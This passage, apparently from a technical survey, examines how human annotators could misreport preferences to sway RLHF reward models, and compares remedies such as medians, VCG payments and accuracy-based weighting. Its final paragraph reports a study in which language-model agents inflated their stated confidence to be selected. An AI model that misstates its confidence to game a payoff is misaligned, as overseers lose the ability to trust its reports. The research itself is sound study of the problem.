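The published proof has a gap for methods that use chance. It assumes that a strategyproof lottery can only combine dictators with rules limited to two outputs. But a strategyproof method could also draw one annotator at random and toss a coin between that person's top two outputs. In the case used for the proof, everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, so this method picks the shared second choice half the time and achieves about half of the best possible welfare.

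The bound still holds, at least for lotteries based on rankings, if the shared choice is much further down everyone's list and the outputs above it are worth only slightly more to the person who ranks them. No lottery can give every rank a high probability. This is consistent with the points mechanism's guarantee, which weakens as the number of options grows, and a language model can produce an enormous number of different answers.

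All these results describe worst cases. They rule out a method that is both strategyproof and good for every possible group, but they don't show how much a typical group would lose. Annotators often agree, and when they do, none of them gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves avoid the 1/k limit by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which lets them use medians.

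### When all the labels go into one pool

Developers often fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons without tracking who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it would win against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model that can give each output any score.

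*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking outputs by fitted reward is the same as ranking them by win rate. The fitted rewards predict each output's average win rate, and the fit is best when these predictions match the labels. An output with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings agree. Feature matching worked in much the same way.

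Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose five annotators compare a brief answer, a thorough one and a garbled one. Three rank them in that order, and the other two rank the thorough answer first, the brief one second and the garbled one last. The table shows the average win rates, ignoring random mistakes.

| | Brief | Thorough | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
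| The two label garbled as better than brief | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| The three also label garbled as better than thorough | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The two annotators who want a thorough answer can make it win by mislabeling only the comparison between the brief and garbled answers. If the other three respond with a similar lie, the brief answer wins again, but the garbled answer now scores higher than the thorough one. This matters because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, RLHF makes outputs more or less likely according to their rewards instead of just picking the winner. Garbled answers would therefore become more likely relative to thorough ones, although all five annotators think the garbled answers are worse.

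The initial lie by the two annotators may still be good for the group. Suppose brief, thorough and garbled answers are worth 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 to each of the other three annotators, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0 to each of the two who lie. The lie changes the answer from brief to thorough, which raises total welfare from 1.7 to 3.15. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where honest labels fail a minority. A chatbot that advises college applicants learns from mostly well-off customers to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers gain slightly, but those who need the grant lose a lot.

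Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The two annotators' lie would then fail, because three of the five still prefer brief to garbled. But majority voting requires several annotators for each pair, and no such rule can be safe from every lie.

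Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested the weakness of Borda count on over 100,000 real votes from LMArena, a website that ranks language models by asking users to compare anonymous answers. In simulations, adding insincere votes equal to about a tenth of the total could raise a model by up to 20 places, and some of the votes that helped the model were on pairs that didn't include it. The simulations don't show how often people cast such votes.

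### Whether annotators do this

There is very little direct evidence that annotators mislabel outputs to sway a model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their labels, but this is an assumption, and many annotators probably don't know the method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that people may have less incentive to misreport if they don't know the rule or what others prefer. A hired annotator may also never use the finished model, in which case misreporting wouldn't harm them but would bring them little benefit.

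Such lies would be hard to detect because developers don't know Fay's true preferences. Even if they knew that an honest Fay would choose b over a 56% of the time, they would need about 70 of her labels for that pair to distinguish 56% from 68% with reasonable confidence.

Labels can also be wrong when annotators aren't being strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harmfulness judgment for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in an annotator's state during the work could also bias the labels. These errors may push a model in a particular direction without anyone intending it, so biased labels are not evidence of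 lying.

Sabotage by outsiders is a separate problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that attackers could promote a favoured model on a poorly protected voting site. Such attackers want a particular model to win, whatever they think of its answers. Fay, by contrast, would be happy to label honestly if the developers always gave her the answers she likes.

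Ordinary users have more reason than hired annotators to influence a chatbot, because they will use it again. Their feedback can also affect later models. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers to help train reward models for GPT-4. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, but they studied how the interface shapes feedback, not whether users give it honestly.

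The closest experiments involve money instead of labels. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only others would meet the AI.

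This is a distorted choice in the bandit's sense, since people gave up a reward to change what an AI would learn. But the sacrifice was tiny. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them about 0.6 cents on average. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam, which reminded them that an AI was learning from them but may also have made them feel watched. Unlike Fay and Gus, participants weren't competing with each other over what the AI would learn.

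Later experiments suggest the behaviour isn't very calculated. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though the researchers told them their responses would no longer be used for training. A person who rejected offers only to influence the AI would have stopped.

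In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They could earn more by accepting unfair offers, both immediately and by teaching the AI to accept unfair offers from them later, but they rejected unfair offers anyway. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators misreport to get more of what they want for themselves, whereas these participants gave up personal gain. If annotators behave similarly, their labels may reflect the standards they think an AI should follow more than their own usual choices.

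## Protecting preference-based training: medians, payments and weights

An annotator loses nothing by mislabelling a pair, so developers can't rely on personal loss to deter false labels, but they can change the effect those labels have. Researchers have proposed taking medians, charging people for their effect on others, and giving more weight to people who prove accurate. Each remedy suits a particular kind of preference.

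| | What people must want | What they can gain by lying | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians | A model that suits them | Little, given enough labels and features that vary independently | Ignores how much people care |
| Payments | A model that suits them, and money | Nothing, if developers can find the best policy | Somebody has to pay |
| Weights | Influence over the training data | Nothing, if the correct answer later comes out | Penalises unusual tastes |

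### Medians

Suppose three people want the office at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the thermostat uses the median of their requests. The person who wants 22 gets 20, and would still get 20 by asking for 26. Asking for less than 20 would only make the room colder, so this person can't gain by lying. If the thermostat used the average instead, asking for 26 would raise the temperature from 20 to 21.3.

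Hervé Moulin's 1980 analysis of such rules covers people with single-peaked preferences, who have one favourite point and like points less the further they are from it on either side. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply here because it is about rules that must work for every possible preference, including that of someone who likes 18 and 22 but hates 20.

The median is safe from strategic reporting only if people care about the temperature itself. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider annotators who want the system to pick their own report. An annotator like this would move their report from 22 towards 20 to become the median. Hao and Duan find that everyone's reports then converge on a single point that may match nobody's opinion.

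Language models have many features, so developers would have to take a median for each one. This still works if each person has a favourite point in a plane and wants the result to be as close to it as possible in a straight line. According to *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025), the total distance is then at most √2 times the minimum, or about 41% above it. But annotators' weights describe how much of one feature a person would give up for another, not a favourite point, and this gives annotators a new way to cheat.

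Suppose Fay now cares a little about friendliness, and Hal joins her and Gus. Output a again has 0.5 detail and 0.5 friendliness, and output b has 0.75 detail and no friendliness. The developers choose whichever output scores higher under the median weights.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Gus | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
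| Hal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| **Medians if all are honest** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| **Medians if Fay reports 0 for friendliness** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Fay's lie moves the median for friendliness away from her true weight. If people were voting on a thermostat setting, a move like that would hurt her, but here it leads to output b, which she prefers. Total welfare falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

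She would have no reason to lie if the developers could also produce an answer with 0.75 of detail and 0.5 of friendliness, since all three would like it at least as much as a or b. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a similar "hyperrectangle" assumption, that a policy's average features can take any combination of values within fixed ranges. The best policy for a given set of medians then makes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive, and as low as possible if it is negative. In effect, people hold a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and nobody gains by voting for the side they dislike.

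Real features rarely vary so freely. An answer can't be both very short and very thorough, and a model that refuses more of the dangerous requests will usually refuse some harmless ones too.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Labels also contain mistakes, and an error in estimating someone's weights can shift a median and create a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with this in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs:

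1. For each annotator separately, find the weights that make that person's labels most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, large enough that it very probably contains the weights the annotator was using. The set is narrow for features that the annotator's pairs tested well and wide for the rest.
3. Pick one point from each annotator's set and take the median of each feature's weight. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of possible medians.
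4. Score each policy by the reward it would earn under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three annotators' estimated weights on emoji are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a policy can set emoji anywhere from −1 to 1. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.2, the true median lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the method sets emoji to 1. If each could be off by up to 0.4, the true median lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Moving emoji in either direction might then do harm, so the method leaves them at 0.

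Let there be k annotators, n labels from each, and d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most an annotator can gain by lying is of order

κ√(d/n),

where κ is large if the annotator's pairs reveal little about some of the policies the developers might choose. The pairs have to cover every policy, because a lie could lead to any of them. Annotators can't influence κ, since the developers choose the pairs. Collecting four times as many labels from each person halves the possible gain.

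If the pairs cover the best policy well, the average welfare lost is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The √(d/k) term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators, k, grows. The k√(d/n) term comes from estimation errors and grows with k. The two terms are equal when n, the number of labels per annotator, is k³, so 100 annotators would need to provide a million labels each. With 1,000 labels each, the sum of the two terms is smallest with about six annotators.

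Those figures are rough, because the formula gives an upper limit and leaves out constants. The limit may also be higher than necessary for large groups. In the emoji example, the range of possible medians was no wider than the range for any one annotator, so the factor of k may come from the proof more than from the method.

The √(d/k) figure is too optimistic for lopsided populations because it relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows. Suppose two-thirds of annotators have a weight of −0.1 on emoji and the other third have a weight of 1. The median is −0.1, so the method sets emoji to −1, for an average reward of −0.27. Setting emoji to 1 would give +0.27. Recruiting more annotators from the same population would not reduce this loss.

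### Voting on each question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) avoid the hyperrectangle assumption by holding votes on questions instead of features. For each question the model will face, developers use each person's reported weights to work out which of two answers that person would choose, then follow the majority.

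This rule would choose output b for Fay, Gus and Hal, because Fay and Hal both prefer it. As in any vote between two options, nobody has a reason to lie, but the group gets the same 1.2 it got when Fay lied. The rule doesn't count how strongly people feel, so they gain nothing by exaggerating, but it also doesn't count how much Gus loses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof when annotators always pick the answer they prefer, each supplies the same share of labels on every question, and the finished model gives answers in the proportions that the fitted rewards predict. On average, people then fare as if the developers had drawn one annotator at random and followed that person's preferences. The lie about garbled answers worked under Borda count because the developers used only the top-scoring answer.

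The researchers compared the effects of applying such rules to real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The comparison shows who gains and loses under each rule, but not whether people would try to manipulate it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. Its method gives groups influence in proportion to their size and limits what they can gain by misreporting their preferences, but doesn't eliminate that gain.

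### Charging people for their influence

Payments let developers take account of how much Gus cares. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

Suppose the rewards in the table for Fay, Gus and Hal are in dollars. If all three are honest, the developers choose output a, which has the highest total. They would also have chosen a without Fay, so she pays nothing. If she lies to get b, Gus and Hal together receive $0.45 instead of $0.80, and she has to pay the $0.35 difference. Since b is worth only $0.05 more to her than a, lying leaves her $0.30 worse off. Gus does have to pay when everyone is honest, because without him the developers would have chosen b. Fay and Hal together would then have received $1.20 instead of $1.00, so Gus pays $0.20 for an answer worth $0.50 to him.

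Honesty is best because of how the charge changes each person's payoff, which becomes

own true reward + others' reported rewards − the most the others could have had alone.

A person's report can't affect the last term, so they want the developers to maximise the sum of the first two. The developers do that if the person reports honestly. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because everyone is known to prefer paying less.

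*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to groups that share one customised model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers prove that without payments, a group can gain by misreporting in almost every case. With VCG-style payments, honesty is always best, and no honest group ends up worse off than if it had received and paid nothing. If the provider's version of each reward model is off by up to ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

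To calculate a group's charge, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without that group, which takes an extra training run for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less compute. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may mean paying some groups instead of charging them.

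The researchers tested the payments with the language model Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. But once its payment was subtracted, the group did better by reporting honestly in every case. To save computation, the researchers chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

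Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let annotators divide 100% between possible answers. In their example, one annotator honestly favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. The system takes the lowest figure anyone gives each answer and rescales the two to total 100%, so the first answer gets a third. If the lone annotator claims 87% to 13%, the first answer gets 60%, the share that annotator wanted. Park and colleagues propose combining opinions differently and charging annotators for moving the result away from what suits the others.

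VCG's guarantee can fail if the developers don't find the best possible outcome, and nobody can search every answer a language model could give. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) try to fix this in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* with an auction called MOSAIC. It generates a limited number of candidate answers and picks one at random, favouring those that advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to produce. The payment formula accounts for this limited search, so honesty is the advertisers' best strategy even with only a few candidates. In 1,250 runs with Llama-2 and made-up advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the ideal result. However, the users who read the answers don't bid, and the auction protects them only by keeping answers close to those of the original model.

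People may also find it hard to put a price on an outcome. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) instead calculate VCG payments from people's comparisons between outcomes, using the same Bradley–Terry model as RLHF. With K comparisons per person, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly like 1/√K. In their simulated case study, the planner pays households for the inconvenience of changing when they use electricity, which is easier to imagine than charging people for their opinions.

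### Who would pay

Charging people for their influence on a shared model is most plausible for advertisers and companies that buy the model, since they already pay for what they get. Park and colleagues suggest that governments could charge annotators through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust their pay. Neither is likely to work well with hired annotators. An annotator who will never use the model would honestly value every answer at zero, so the developers would learn nothing about which answer is better. Ordinary users do care about the answers, but many would stop giving feedback if it could cost them money.

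Charges also measure preferences by what people would pay, so the model would tend to suit people with more to spend. Peer prediction, an older group of methods that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions alongside VCG, pays people for subjective reports even when nobody can check them. These payments would have to outweigh what an annotator could gain from a more favourable model.

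### Weighting people by accuracy

Hao and Duan's 2024 method uses influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, annotators state how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of their reports. It later finds out from customers' experience which answer was in fact better, counts this as 1 or 0, and updates each annotator's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − rate × average squared error).

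When reports are scored by squared error, people do best by reporting what they really believe. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.28 if they report 80%. Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Under this system, the same person could expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 60%, and 0.6 if they report 80%.

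Under the squared-error rule, the most accurate annotator gradually gains most of the influence. Compared with relying on that person from the start, the system's total extra error grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra error per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

All of this assumes that one answer really is better. If Dana and Emil disagree about the temperature, neither is inaccurate. Suppose customers prefer the brief answer 80% of the time. An annotator who likes thorough answers and reports 90% in their favour has an expected squared error of 0.65. A second annotator, who ignores their own taste and predicts what customers will say, reports 20% for the thorough answer and has an expected error of 0.16. At a rate of 0.1, the first annotator's expected weight after 50 rounds is only about 8% of the second's. The rule therefore encourages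 annotators to report honestly what they expect the majority to want and to keep their own preferences to themselves.

In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan move to questions that do have correct answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. Traffic sensors can confirm after a delay whether the road was congested. Hao and Duan acknowledge that developers have no such check for ordinary crowdsourced tasks. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong 5% of the time, someone who is 90% sure does best to report 86%.

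They also fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to detect whether a channel was in use from real WiFi recordings. Their method corrected more of GPT-2's errors than any of the alternatives, including the median. But the reports came from radio measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how human annotators would respond to the weights.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) weights feedback from unvetted chatbot users by a quality signal based on known performance differences between models. Such a signal can help filter out careless users, but someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style may look careless too. The choice of whom to filter out can change results substantially. Filtering by Ghafouri and colleagues moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

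Hao and Duan's proof also assumes that annotators want only weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the finished model does, which gives them another reason to misreport. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a similar conflict on language models acting as agents. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected as one of the most confident agents, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 96% of eligible agents moved above the cutoff. Adding a squared-error penalty reduced the rise to 0.070, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.
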